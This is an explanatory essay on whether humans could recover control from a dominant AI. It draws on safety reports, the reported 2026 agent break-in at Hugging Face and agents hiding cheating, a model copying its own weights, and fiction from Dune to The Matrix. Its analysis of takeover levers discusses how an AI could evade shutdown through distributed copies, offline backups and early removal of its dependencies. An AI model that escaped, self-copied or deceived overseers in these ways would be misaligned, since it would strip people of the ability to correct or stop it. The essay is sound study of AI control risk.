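# Could humans recover control from dominant AI? What fiction and scenario analysis say

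## What AI dominance and recovering control mean

AI dominance is a hypothetical state in which AI systems, rather than people, decide important matters, and people cannot overrule them by ordinary means such as a vote, a court order or an off switch. Recovering control would mean that people regain the lasting ability to decide those matters themselves. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, traces worry about losing control to AI back to founders of computing such as Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener. Novelists and film-makers have often imagined people resisting ruling machines, and researchers and governments now treat the prospect of AI dominance as a practical problem.

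Recovering control from a dominant AI is hard to study because no AI system has ever been dominant. Engineers have stopped misbehaving systems, but none of those systems had power over people. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell asked at a conference in November 2026, "How do we retain power forever over entities far more powerful than ourselves?" The question of recovery arises only if people fail to retain that power. Any answer depends on the abilities of an AI that does not yet exist, and on what condition people would be in after it became dominant.

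### The main terms

An AI takeover is the event or process by which AI systems become dominant against human wishes. For example, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) might copy themselves to data centres in several countries, seize payment and military networks, and defeat each attempt to remove them. A rogue AI, meaning a system that acts outside human control in ways its developers and users did not intend, can exist without a takeover. In July 2026, agents under test at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argue that the episode followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would, but that the agents did not escalate to treating humans as obstacles to overcome or aiming for full control.

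The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder dominate the world. He compared it with the position of the United States between 1945 and 1949, when it alone had nuclear weapons and perhaps held such a lead but did not use it to impose a world government. An AI system might likewise leave its advantage unused and let ministries and parliaments carry on for years, so people would still be governing themselves when they lost any chance of winning a contest against it. AI could also become dominant without anyone holding such a lead, if people handed decisions over to it.

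Because of that last possibility, Bengio and colleagues distinguish active from passive loss of control. In the active kind, AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control. For example, an agent might disable the software that monitors it and copy itself to an outside server. In the passive kind, people stop exercising control because they rely on AI too much. Staff at a benefits office might approve every recommendation from an AI system until none of them can assess a claim unaided. As a small real example, Bengio and colleagues cite a clinical study in which doctors became about 6% worse at detecting tumours without AI after several months of working with it. The study measured a decline in skill, which is far from a loss of authority, but people who want to regain authority will need such skills.

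Researchers disagree about how quickly humans would lose control to AI. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) review the literature in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* and find that some expect a quick, overt takeover, while others expect AI-induced weaknesses to build up until a trigger causes a collapse. An active loss of control could also be slow, with an AI system undermining its overseers over many years. Gradual disempowerment, the loss of human influence through many separate decisions to hand work and authority to AI, is slow and involves no revolt.

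Lock-in is a situation so stable that later generations cannot change it. Suppose a government writes one curriculum into AI systems that run every school, repair their own hardware and prevent changes to their own code. Children born a century later would learn that curriculum whether or not anyone alive still agreed with it.

The point of no return is the moment after which humans can no longer change who is in control. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, argued in a 2020 essay that planners should care more about this moment than about a visible takeover, because the point of no return may come first. For example, it might be when the first copy of a hostile system leaves the laboratory, months before anybody notices a problem.

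By definition, nobody can recover control after the point of no return, so much of the disagreement about recovery is about whether that point always comes before AI dominance begins. If it does, dominance is permanent, and resistance of the kind shown in fiction could not succeed. If AI systems could come to rule while they still needed something that people supplied, or while their control was incomplete, recovery would be possible for a time. The disagreement would then be about how long that period might last and whether people could use it.

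### Whether "loss of control" leaves room for recovery

Official definitions of loss of control differ on how hard it must be to regain control. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report described AI systems operating outside anyone's control with "no clear path to regaining control", which allows for a path that nobody can yet see. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses nearly the same wording. For the 2026 edition of the report, Bengio and colleagues changed the definition so that regaining control must be "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases an emergency response scheme on the distinction between extremely costly and impossible. In that scheme, the impossible cases all involve lock-in but not necessarily extinction, and they range from dystopia to the complete marginalisation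 of humanity.

Other definitions leave out recovery. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 40 experts appointed by the General Assembly, published its first thematic brief in September 2026. Its press release for the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), defines loss of control as humans being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI similarly refers to humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

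Russell called the July break-in a significant loss of control, which is fair under the wider definitions. It probably would not count under Bengio and colleagues' definition, because people ended it and the harm, though real, was not extreme. So "loss of control has already happened" and "loss of control remains hypothetical" can both be true, depending on the definition. Dominance is narrower than either usage, because an AI system can escape its operators without deciding anything that matters to anyone else.

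### Four outcomes that people confuse

Extinction is the simplest outcome to define, and it rules out recovery because no humans would remain. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts consider extinction a real possibility, while others expect that AI systems will never develop the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

In a different outcome, people survive, perhaps in comfort, but AI systems make every important decision. Writers on existential risk often group this with extinction. Barrett and colleagues, for example, list durable disempowerment and unrecoverable collapse alongside the end of the species. A high estimate of "existential risk from AI" is therefore not always a prediction that everyone dies, and evidence that some people would survive a takeover is weak evidence that they could reverse it.

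People disagree about how bad it would be for humans to survive without power. The usual view treats losing control as a hazard, which is bad because of the harm that may follow. Barrett and colleagues also record the view that losing control is a harm in itself, whatever follows. Someone who holds the usual view may see little reason to recover control from benevolent machines that run things well. One reply is that people would have no remedy if the machines stopped doing so.

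Partial agency, in which people decide some things and not others, lies between powerlessness and recovery. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that control exists at different levels, so losing it at one level need not mean losing it at those above, and that it is always relative to somebody, so one group may have it in a situation where another has lost it. A town under AI dominance might run its own school and waterworks but have no say over energy, defence or whether a data centre replaces the next valley's farms. The paper also cites the philosopher Adam Bales, who distinguishes three forms of disempowerment: domination, where AI systems actively exercise power over people; incapacitation, where they undermine people's power to get what they want; and disenfranchisement, where they play the key role in settling humanity's future. The townspeople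 escape domination and most of the incapacitation but remain disenfranchised.

Full recovery requires much more than defeating an AI system. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. In their account, people must be able to choose their goals and change them later. They also need a working loop in which they sense what is going on, decide what to do and intervene. They need enough capacity to cope with whatever gets in the way, which cybernetics, the study of control and feedback, calls requisite variety. The groups that do the separate parts of the work must also pursue compatible goals.

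Removing a dominant AI would not necessarily restore human control. Suppose that survivors switch off every dominant AI system, but nobody alive knows how to run the power grid. They can choose their goals freely but will reach very few of them. Chin and colleagues make the related point that people can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI system gaining it.

Chin and colleagues' definition also has a more debatable consequence. It does not require command over AI, so people living alongside far more capable machines would count as being in control if they reliably achieved their goals. Whether that amounts to recovery depends on why they could do so. If the machines merely tolerated it and could stop at any time, the ability would not be lasting and people would have only partial agency. If something outside the machines' control secured it, calling it recovery seems justified.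 The definition is also very broad, and Chin and colleagues accept that, by their standard, loss-of-control scenarios have existed for a long time. This makes it more useful for checking whether people have recovered control than for detecting AI dominance.

### Who or what would be dominant

Most stories have one ruling machine. A single dominant AI would leave people no rival power to turn to, but it might have a single weak point, and recovering control would then depend on whether people could reach it. Dominance could also be spread across many AI systems that run companies, armies and ministries, with none in charge of the rest. People might then play some of them off against others, but they might also find no one to negotiate with and no single system whose shutdown would make much difference.

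The remaining possibility is that a small group of people rules through AI. Control is relative to somebody, and here the rulers have kept it while everyone else has lost it. To the rest of the population, the result may look much like rule by machines. One case can also turn into another. Barrett and colleagues mention control inversion, in which an AI system comes to control its supposed controllers, and a ruler who depends on AI for every report and every order is an obvious candidate.

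The other kinds of dominance can also result from human choice. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes the possibility that people deliberately release highly autonomous AI systems. Bengio and colleagues list motives someone might have for directing an AI system to undermine human control, including malice, a belief that humans ought to have less control over AI, and emotional attachment to AI systems. A resistance would then face human opponents as well as machines, and some of those people would be acting on sincere beliefs.

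### What each kind of source can show

Fiction can show that an outcome is conceivable and suggest a mechanism that nobody had thought of, but it can't show how often that mechanism would work. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued in a 2007 essay on generalising from fictional evidence that authors pick events because they make a story. A film about a robot war is therefore not even weak evidence about robot wars, yet it still shifts the audience's expectations towards what it depicts. Plots about recovery are biased towards machines that humans can beat, because a war that humans lose in the first hour gives a novelist little to write about. The machines in novels therefore tend to be slow, or talkative, or to have a weakness that a few brave characters can exploit. Authors choose bleak endings too, so a grim story deserves no more credit as a forecast than a cheerful one.

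The same few themes also recur. Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal (2019) surveyed 300 fictional and non-fictional works about intelligent machines and identified four hopes, each with a matching fear. One pair is the hope of using AI to gain power over others and the fear that AI will rise up against its makers. When machines rebel in dozens of stories, the similarity reflects an old pattern of hope and fear at least as much as independent thinking about technology.

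The detailed scenarios that researchers write to explore how events might unfold have a different weakness, which is that they seem more likely than they are. In a 1983 paper, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported an experiment on professional forecasters. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in the coming year. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be suspended. The second group gave higher estimates, although the two events together cannot be more likely than a suspension alone, since relations are suspended whenever both events happen.

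The arithmetic is easy to apply to a plan for recovery. Say that people must notice what has happened, find a safe way to communicate, agree on a plan, disable the AI systems, and keep food and power flowing afterwards. Give each step an 80% chance, provided that the steps before it have succeeded. The chance that the whole plan works is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33,

or about one in three, for a plan in which every single step looked like a good bet. With ten such steps it falls to about 11%.

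This is a reason to be careful with any one scenario, but it does not settle the general question. Several routes may lead to the same outcome, and if they are mutually exclusive, their probabilities add, so six routes at 5% each give a 30% chance. An AI takeover story also becomes less likely with each necessary step, just as a resistance story does. Bengio and colleagues note that an AI system would have to use several capabilities in combination, over long periods and in the real world, to bring about a loss of control. Backcasting, which starts from an imagined future and works back to what people could do now, has the same problem, but it can identify measures that would help on many routes.

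Tabletop exercises are role-played crises in which participants, often officials, respond to a scripted scenario. They provide evidence about how people respond, such as whom they call, who believes they have the legal power to cut off a data centre, and how long a group waits for certainty before acting. Because the organisers write the AI's moves or ask a person to play it, the exercises provide almost no evidence about the AI itself. A win for the humans may result from how the organisers wrote the scenario.

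Experiments on real systems avoid that difficulty. In one laboratory study that Bengio and colleagues describe, a model copied what researchers had presented as its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to new servers when it had the opportunity. In other tests, models could not reliably pass the identity checks required to rent computing power. But both results come from systems far short of dominance, in conditions that researchers arranged. Models also now regularly recognise such tests as tests, so their behaviour in them is a poorer guide to how they behave elsewhere.

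### Where things stand

In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control. They reported that agents still failed on longer tasks, and that most of the troubling behaviour had appeared in laboratories, where it usually broke down or was discovered. That summer, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, agents got past network restrictions in working company systems and tried to hide that they had cheated, with no human directing the individual steps. The panel defines control only by whether people can reliably direct, constrain or stop a system. It concluded in September that halting those agents gives no assurance of control over more capable ones, but did not estimate how likely a severe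 loss of control is or when it might happen. Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the panel, so the two judgements are not wholly independent. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, Britain's AI Security Institute (2026), a government body, wrote to the prime minister on 29 November that it believes, with great uncertainty, that AI capabilities could on the present course advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, and that no reliable evidence shows today's safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems.

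## Stories in which humans win back control

Many well-known stories about ruling machines end with people winning, and in the best of them the victory depends on more than courage and luck. A machine that rules the world needs hardware to run on, a channel for its orders and subordinates to carry them out, and its enemies can attack any of these. Authors choose how their stories end, so the endings are not evidence of how likely people would be to win. But in five influential examples, people overthrow an established ruler by a method that readers can examine.

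### *Dune* and the people behind the machines

Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* (1965) takes place more than ten thousand years after the Butlerian Jihad, a revolt in which humanity destroyed its computers, thinking machines and conscious robots. SlashFilm's *What Happened To The Thinking Machines In The Dune Universe* points out that Herbert's own novels mention the revolt only in passing. The main explanation comes early in *Dune*, when an old woman from the Bene Gesserit order tells the young hero, Paul Atreides, that people once turned their thinking over to machines in the hope of becoming free, but that this "only permitted other men with machines to enslave them".

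The rulers in Herbert's original were therefore human. Popular Science's *‘Dune’ tried to warn us against AI* describes them as a class of technocrats whom people feared more than they feared AI. O'Reilly's critical study *Frank Herbert* (1981) quotes a 1968 newspaper article in which Herbert returned to the idea. Writing as if from 2068, he described a bloody revolt against computer control after stored data had been used to persecute people with minority views. The rebels destroyed most of the computers and erased the data. Herbert wrote the article after the novel, so it is only weak evidence of what he had in mind in 1965. In *God Emperor of Dune* (1981), a character explains that the rebels in the novels were also attacking an attitude, because they hated how much machines had come to guide their lives.

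If the machines were tools, the rebels could win by defeating the owners and breaking the equipment that gave the owners power, without having to outwit a superior mind. Herbert does not explain how they managed it, but his chronology has the revolt last 93 years. He pays more attention to what came afterwards, and is unusual in imagining how a society might keep running after destroying the machines it relied on. The victors banned any machine "in the likeness of a human mind" and trained people to do the work that computers had done. Mentats, who are human computers, store vast amounts of data and calculate probabilities. The Spacing Guild's navigators steer ships between the stars using higher mathematics and a drug that lets them see a little way into the future.

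In *History and Historical Effect in Frank Herbert's Dune*, DiTommaso (1992) traces the revolt's harmful effects through the novel. Technology came to a halt, religion gained at the expense of science, and society settled into fixed feudal ranks under an emperor. A labourer on a poor planet would probably never earn enough to leave it. The Guild gained a monopoly on space travel and great influence over banking and war. Humanity as a whole took its decisions back from the machines and their owners, but most individuals came under new masters. DiTommaso also notes that Herbert believed people to be inherently unequal, so the feudal outcome may reflect his politics more than the likely effects of banning computers.

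The version in which an AI rules comes from prequels about the revolt that Herbert's son Brian and the novelist Kevin J. Anderson began publishing in 2002, sixteen years after Herbert's death. The bookseller Powell's reproduces the prologue of the first, *Dune: The Butlerian Jihad*, in which AI comes to power in stages. Most people have left everyday work to machines and lost their ambition. This allows twenty rebels, who call themselves Titans, to reprogram the machines to fight, conquer most of the known galaxy and rule it for a century. Then one Titan, who wants more time for his pleasures, gives his AI network too much access. It seizes his planet and spreads to the others before the Titans can warn one another. Under the name Omnius, it rules these planets for a thousand years.

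But Omnius never conquers everyone. Independent worlds on the edge of its territory keep their own governments, fleets and scientists. In *Dune: The Battle of Corrin* (2004), Omnius sends most of its forces against their capital. While that fleet is travelling, the humans use an experimental form of instant travel to reach the undefended machine worlds and bomb them with nuclear weapons. They lose about a tenth of their ships on each jump. The bombs destroy every copy of Omnius except one and kill the billions of humans held captive on those worlds. The surviving copy holds out for almost twenty years. Meanwhile, a religious movement starts smashing anything that resembles a thinking machine, including medical equipment that people badly need.

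### Striking at the centre

In James Cameron's film *The Terminator* (1984), the American military trusts a computer network called Skynet to run its defences. Skynet becomes self-aware, decides that all humans are a threat and starts a nuclear war. Its machines then hunt the survivors and keep some of them alive as labourers. John Connor teaches the prisoners to storm the camp fences and destroy the machines, and by 2029 his guerrillas have smashed Skynet's defence grid. Filmsite's *The Terminator (1984)* recounts how Kyle Reese, a soldier from 2029, explains that the humans had won and killing Connor then would have made no difference. Skynet therefore sent an assassin back to 1984 to kill Connor's mother before he was born.

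Cameron shows the future war only in glimpses, and Reese never explains how guerrillas broke the defences of a superintelligent computer. The clearest reason they succeed is the way Skynet fights. After one devastating strike, it spends years on patrols and labour camps, and builds cyborgs to infiltrate the few remaining human settlements, as EBSCO's *The Terminator (film)* describes. The camps bring together desperate people with nothing to lose, and the years of fighting let them learn which tactics work. They win only after most of humanity has died, and their victory is insecure because the defeated Skynet still has a time machine. A real AI would not have one, but it might have other last resorts, such as a hidden copy of itself or a biological weapon.

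Daniel H. Wilson, who trained as a roboticist, gives a much fuller account of a human victory in his novel *Robopocalypse* (2011). A scientist creates an AI called Archos in a sealed laboratory, and it kills him by removing the oxygen from the room. It then infects household robots and other machines, and for months stages isolated attacks that look like malfunctions to see how people react. In the main assault, driverless cars hunt pedestrians, aircraft crash into streets and lifts drop their passengers. Civilisation collapses almost at once. The machines put millions of survivors in labour camps and replace parts of some prisoners' bodies with mechanical ones.

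The survivors begin by wrecking roads and buildings, which makes it harder for the robots to travel. Members of the Osage Nation in Oklahoma capture walking scout robots and reprogram them. For about two years the groups fight separately because Archos jams satellite communications. A teenager in London then destroys the tower that sends the jamming signal, which lets the groups share what they know and plan a joint attack.

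In Japan, an elderly repairman frees his android companion from Archos's control, and she broadcasts a signal that frees other humanoid robots. Some of them decide to help the humans. Near Archos's bunker in Alaska, robotic parasites attack the human soldiers and turn their corpses into weapons. The parasites cannot take over robots, so a squad of freed robots goes on alone. A girl whose eyes the machines had replaced guides the squad by radio, since her implants let her see inside machines. One of the robots disables the antenna that Archos uses to command its armies, then destroys the computer that runs Archos.

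Wilson's sequence makes more sense than a single heroic assault would. The groups re-establish communication before they attempt anything large, and each side's losses and captures change what it can do next. But Archos makes their task much easier than necessary by commanding a worldwide army through one antenna, leaving its soldiers open to a broadcast that frees them, and giving a prisoner eyes that she can use against it.

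### Destroying a network that both sides need

In Dan Simmons's novel *The Fall of Hyperion* (1990), AIs dominate humanity more subtly. People live on many planets joined by portals called farcasters. The portals come from the TechnoCore, a society of AIs that broke away from human ownership centuries earlier and now advises the human government. Elected politicians remain in office, but they rely on the Core's predictions and do not understand the technology that holds their civilisation together. Nobody knows where the Core's hardware is. Some of the AIs plan to get rid of humanity and have arranged an interstellar invasion for which another group of humans gets the blame.

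The head of the government, Meina Gladstone, discovers that the Core is hidden inside the portal network, where it uses the brains of human travellers for computing. She orders her military to destroy the network. People passing through the portals die, families are permanently separated, and worlds that depended on imports fall into hunger and disorder. A mob kills Gladstone. In two later novels, *Endymion* (1996) and *The Rise of Endymion* (1997), the Core turns out to have survived and allied itself with a church that rules much of humanity. Gladstone ended one form of AI dominance, but people did not keep the control she had won for them.

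Her plan can work even against intelligent AIs. The network hid them well and gave them computing power. They had good reason to expect that no government would destroy its own civilisation to reach them, but they misjudged how far one leader would go when the alternative looked like extinction.

### Using one AI against another

The American television series *Person of Interest* (2011–2016) begins with an AI that is not dominant. Harold Finch, a programmer, has built the Machine, which searches surveillance data for terrorist plots on behalf of the United States government. He distrusts it and restricts what it can do. A private company, Decima, acquires a rival system, Samaritan. Decima's head believes that a superior intelligence ought to rule, and the company manufactures a terrorist crisis to persuade officials to connect Samaritan to the government's surveillance feeds. Once Samaritan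 is running, Decima's head asks it for its commands. Samaritan governs in secret, manipulating elections and having people killed when it judges them a threat to its order, while public life continues much as before.

Finch's group has an early chance to stop this. The Machine directs them to a congressman whose support will help bring Samaritan online, and they realise that it wants them to kill him. They refuse. By the end of the series, Finch releases a virus that destroys Samaritan and many of the world's computer systems, and will destroy the Machine too. Samaritan tries to escape by sending a copy of itself to a satellite. John Reese, Finch's partner, dies defending a rooftop while a copy of the Machine follows Samaritan's copy to the satellite and defeats it.

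In earlier simulations on isolated computers, the Machine lost every fight against Samaritan. It wins the real one only after the virus has destroyed almost all of Samaritan, so the humans need both the Machine's help and the damage the virus does to shared infrastructure. Even after they win, it is unclear who is in control. The surviving Machine respects human choices because Finch taught it to, but it can still watch everybody, and no voter or court has authority over it. People have regained much of their freedom, but only because the Machine allows it, which is closer to partial agency than to full recovery of control.

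The table lists the methods people use in these stories. The *Dune* prequels have a separate entry because they change both the ruler and how people overthrow it.

| Work | Lever | Machine weakness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Dune* | Mass revolt, then trained people in place of computers | The machines are tools of human rulers | Stalled technology and feudal rule |
| *Dune* prequels | Surprise attack from free worlds | Most forces are away from home | Billions of deaths, including captives |
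| *The Terminator* | Guerrilla attack on the defence grid | Central defences and a slow war | Most of humanity dead |
| *The Fall of Hyperion* | Destruction of the portal network | The AIs live inside it | Isolation, hunger and disorder |
| *Robopocalypse* | Defecting robots and a strike on the bunker | One antenna, one main computer, soldiers that a signal can free | Collapse of civilisation |
| *Person of Interest* | A virus and an allied AI | Shared networks and a surviving rival | Widespread damage; an unaccountable AI remains |

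### Which levers would work against a competent AI

A capable AI would remove any weakness it could easily fix before people noticed the danger. People could exploit such a weakness only if the AI blundered. Other weaknesses come from something the AI needs or a trade-off it cannot escape, and these would give people a chance even against an AI that made few mistakes.

The single point of failure is the easiest weakness to fix, because software can be in many places at once. Suppose that a resistance has a 90% chance of destroying each site that holds a copy of the AI, and that the attempts are independent. Its chance of destroying all of twenty sites is

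0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12,

and with a hundred sites it falls to about 3 in 100,000. Omnius illustrates the problem, since the one copy that survives keeps the war going for almost two decades. Later writers of *Terminator* stories saw it too. In *Terminator 3* (2003), the heroes go looking for Skynet's central computer and discover that it is a program spread across thousands of machines. In a 1990 comic, *The Terminator: Tempest*, the resistance destroys the master control, but the rest of the network keeps fighting because it does not need a leader. An AI could even use people's hope of finding a weak point against them. In *Terminator Salvation* (2009), Skynet leaks a fake shutdown signal, and the resistance's commanders give away the position of their headquarters by transmitting it.

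If an AI's copies share a flaw, a virus that works on one may work on all of them, which is how Finch's virus can threaten Samaritan almost everywhere at once. The AI could protect itself by making its copies different from one another, but their goals might then diverge. It could also keep a few copies offline, out of the virus's reach. A shared flaw is therefore a more promising target than a central computer, although people would have to find it in a system cleverer than themselves and exploit it before the AI repaired it.

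When machines fight slowly and carelessly, it is mostly because the author is helping the humans. Archos rehearses its attacks on people for months, which warns them, and one attack is so alarming that it makes a congresswoman more determined to pass a law against dangerous robots. Omnius leaves its worlds undefended. A competent planner would avoid both errors. A long war doesn't necessarily favour people either, because the machines can also learn. Reese recalls that Skynet's early infiltrators had rubber skin and were easy to spot, but the newer ones have living tissue and are very hard to tell from humans.

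Still, an AI might have a good reason to hold back. Archos is fascinated by life and wants to study it, so killing everything would defeat its purpose. A real AI might similarly want to preserve factories, living people or the natural world, which would limit how freely it could use its most destructive weapons. Because this restraint would come from its goals, it would not disappear as the AI became more intelligent. People could exploit the restraint only if they knew what the AI valued and it had no less destructive way to defeat them.

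Defectors present a harder problem for the AI. It could easily secure the radio channel that frees Archos's robots. But an AI that runs a planet needs subordinates that can act without constant instructions, and the more capable they are, the more they can do if they stop obeying. A dominant AI would have much the same trouble controlling its subordinates as people have controlling AI. It might solve this better than people have, for instance by using close copies of itself. If it relied on human helpers, it would also have to keep them loyal. In the *Dune* prequels, Vorian Atreides serves the machines until he learns that one of them has murdered a child, and then becomes one of the revolt's leading generals.

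An allied AI could match a competent opponent in speed and skill, which no human guerrilla could do. But a competent opponent would expect such an ally. In *Person of Interest*, Samaritan hunts the Machine for most of two seasons and almost destroys it. A useful ally would have to exist before the takeover, stay beyond the dominant AI's reach and be strong enough to make a difference. People would also need reasons to trust it beyond its own assurances, since an ally able to overthrow a dominant AI could replace it.

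Of the methods in these stories, destroying shared infrastructure depends least on the machines making a mistake, because even an AI that plans far better than people may still need electricity, chips or a network. The method fails against an AI that can power, repair and reproduce its own hardware without human labour, or one that has already taken control of whatever people would use to cut it off. Gladstone succeeds because her warships still obey her and she moves before the Core can leave the network. An AI that understood these two weaknesses would try to remove them early, probably while it still seemed helpful.

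Even when humans have a way to win back control, they have to survive using it. Gladstone's order does so much harm because her civilisation has spent centuries organising itself around the portals, and hardly anyone has prepared to live without them. The trained minds of *Dune* would not have beaten the Core, but worlds with their own food, skills and local government would have suffered far less when the portals closed. Their leaders could also have threatened much earlier to close the portals, and the AIs would have had more reason to believe the threat.

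## Stories in which resistance fails, is absorbed or comes too late

In fiction, the rebels who win usually know who rules them, want to be free and still have something to fight with. Writers who doubt that people could recover control tend to take away one of these advantages and follow the consequences. Their stories are useful for the reasons they give for failure, which vary widely and in several cases don't depend on the machines being clever.

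### The AI expects the attempt

In "The Evitable Conflict", the last story in Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950), four computers called the Machines plan the economy of a peaceful world. Then small things start to go wrong. A steel company makes too much steel, a canal in Mexico falls two months behind schedule, and a mercury mine in Spain loses output. Stephen Byerley, the elected World Co-ordinator, finds that people connected with these failures belong to the Society for Humanity, a group of powerful men who want to do without the Machines. He concludes that they are trying to discredit the Machines by ignoring their advice, and he plans to outlaw the Society.

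Susan Calvin, an expert on robots, tells Byerley that he has it backwards. Whenever an executive disobeys, the Machine records this, works out how far and in which direction he tends to stray, and adjusts its next instruction to compensate. Suppose a factory manager always makes 10% less than the Machine tells him to. If the Machine needs 900 tonnes, it asks for 1,000, and he produces 900 while believing that he has defied it. Calvin thinks the Machines arranged the recent errors themselves so that their opponents would lose their posts. They do it gently because they may harm individuals only as much as protecting humanity requires. Deseret News (2026) points out that Byerley cannot imagine the computers acting against political opponents, which helps to explain why he suspects everyone else first.

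Other ways of resisting look no more promising. One of Byerley's deputies explains that a Machine rejects any figure that conflicts with the rest of its data, so saboteurs would have to forge an entire set of consistent data. People also cannot inspect the Machines unaided, because earlier computers helped to build the current ones, according to Shmoop's *I, Robot "The Evitable Conflict" Summary*. When Byerley asks the Machines what has gone wrong, they reply that the matter "admits of no explanation". Calvin takes this to mean that they have an explanation but think hearing it would make people unhappier.

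Her theory has weak points. The Machines can correct only for disobedience they can predict. A manager who tossed a coin before each decision would defeat the correction on any one occasion, although a Machine could still allow for his average behaviour and arrange for him to lose his job. Calvin also admits that she is guessing, and her theory is hard to disprove, since she can count every failure of the Machines as a sign of their skill. The Machines also still need people to grade cotton, because the buyers who do it by touch cannot explain how. Another deputy boasts that his region could manage without its Machine if it had to, but nobody in the story tries.

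When Byerley protests that humanity has lost its say in its future, Calvin answers that it never had one, because economic forces, the climate and war always decided. She is partly right, but the Machines identify their opponents and remove them from positions of influence, which slumps and droughts never did. People could also learn to cope with a drought, since it did not adapt to their efforts.

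In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), the American government gives a computer, Colossus, sole control of its nuclear missiles and seals it off so that nobody can interfere with it. Colossus joins forces with its Soviet counterpart, and they threaten to destroy cities unless people obey. Colossus's designer, Charles Forbin, lives under constant surveillance. He persuades Colossus to allow him private nights with a colleague who pretends to be his lover, and she carries messages between him and his staff. They try to disarm the missiles under cover of routine servicing. Colossus watches in silence, then ends the resistance with deadly force. In the 1970 film, *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, it detonates two of the missiles in their silos while technicians are working on them.

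Forbin's team cannot act quickly, because there are many missiles and the team can reach each one only when it is due for servicing. Every visit gives Colossus another chance to notice the plot. Colossus also loses nothing by waiting, since a plot it understands is less dangerous than one it has forced into greater secrecy.

In the sequel, *The Fall of Colossus* (1974), people do bring the computer down, but only after a radio message from Mars tells them how. They cannot check why the Martians want to help. In *Colossus and the Crab* (1977), the Martians come to take a large part of the Earth's oxygen. The rebels had trusted them as allies against Colossus, and bringing it down had removed their own best defence. Forbin tries to revive Colossus to fight the Martians.

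### Kindness that nobody may refuse

Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947) appeared three years before "The Evitable Conflict", but after Asimov had published his Three Laws of Robotics, which forbid robots to harm people or let them come to harm. In *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of “benevolence”*, Stoddard treats the story as a reply to Asimov. Williamson looked at benevolent robots from a different angle instead of returning to the older theme of hostile ones.

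In the story (Astounding Science Fiction, 1947), Underhill sells clumsy household androids in a small town. One day he finds a new showroom full of sleek black humanoids, whose makers have instructed them to serve and obey, and to guard people from harm. The next morning one of them asks Underhill to sign over his business in exchange for their service. When he refuses, it tells him, "You have no choice, really", and politely suggests that he consult his lawyer.

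After that, no one threatens him or needs to. One of his salesmen resigns because a humanoid has told him that he no longer has to work. A customer returns her android. The bank, which has received a large deposit from the humanoids, refuses to lend him more and insists that he repay his loans on time. The haulage company that brings his last delivery has already signed itself over to them. When he drives through a red light, a humanoid stops him and explains that people will soon not drive at all. Each person who accepts the humanoids' offer has an understandable reason, but leaves those who refuse with fewer customers, suppliers and officials to turn to.

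Once in charge, the humanoids take away anything with which people might hurt themselves. They drug unhappy people and operate on the brains of those whom drugs do not help. Underhill's lodger, Sledge, is their inventor and has spent decades trying to undo his work. A single brain on a distant planet controls every humanoid, and Sledge builds a weapon to destroy it. Hopeful authors give their machines this kind of weakness, and Sledge knows more about it than anyone alive, but his weapon has no effect. The humanoids operate on him. He wakes up cheerful and convinced that he had imagined everything, and Underhill hurriedly assures the humanoids that he is happy too.

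The humanoids remove people's reasons to rebel, whereas a cruel ruler keeps supplying them. Where that fails, they remove the wish to rebel. They also treat opposition as a symptom, so the more strongly someone objects, the more certain they are that he needs treatment. The Kirkus review of *The Humanoids* calls the ending of the original story "chilling" and finds the later novel (1949) more hopeful. But the novel's hero accepts the humanoids only after they have altered his mind, so his approval means very little.

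### A rebellion with a place in the system

In *The Matrix* and its two sequels (1999–2003), by Lana and Lilly Wachowski, machines grow people in pods, draw power from their bodies and keep their minds in a simulation of ordinary life. Some people escape to Zion, an underground city, and raid the simulation to free others. They believe a prophecy that a saviour will end the war, and they think a young man named Neo is that saviour.

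Halfway through the story, Neo meets the Architect, the program that designed the simulation, and learns that the machines planned for all of this. Almost everyone accepts the simulation if they have some choice about it, even one they are barely aware of. About 1% reject it, and they would eventually destabilise it if they stayed inside. The machines let them leave, allow Zion to grow, and then destroy it. The saviour's job is to choose 23 people to found the next Zion, and five earlier saviours have done so.

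Escaping to Zion gives people a better life, but it also helps the machines by drawing off the people most likely to cause trouble and collecting them in one place. The rebels would find it very hard to tell that this was happening. Each successful raid would look like progress, and they would see fewer of the failures that might have made them suspicious.

Neo's refusal to play his part does not save Zion by itself. He can bargain with the machines because a program called Smith has copied itself over everyone in the simulation, and the machines cannot remove it. Neo travels to their city and offers to stop Smith in exchange for peace. He lets Smith take him over while he is connected to the machines, which allows them to destroy every copy. They call off their attack on Zion and promise to release anyone who wants to leave the simulation.

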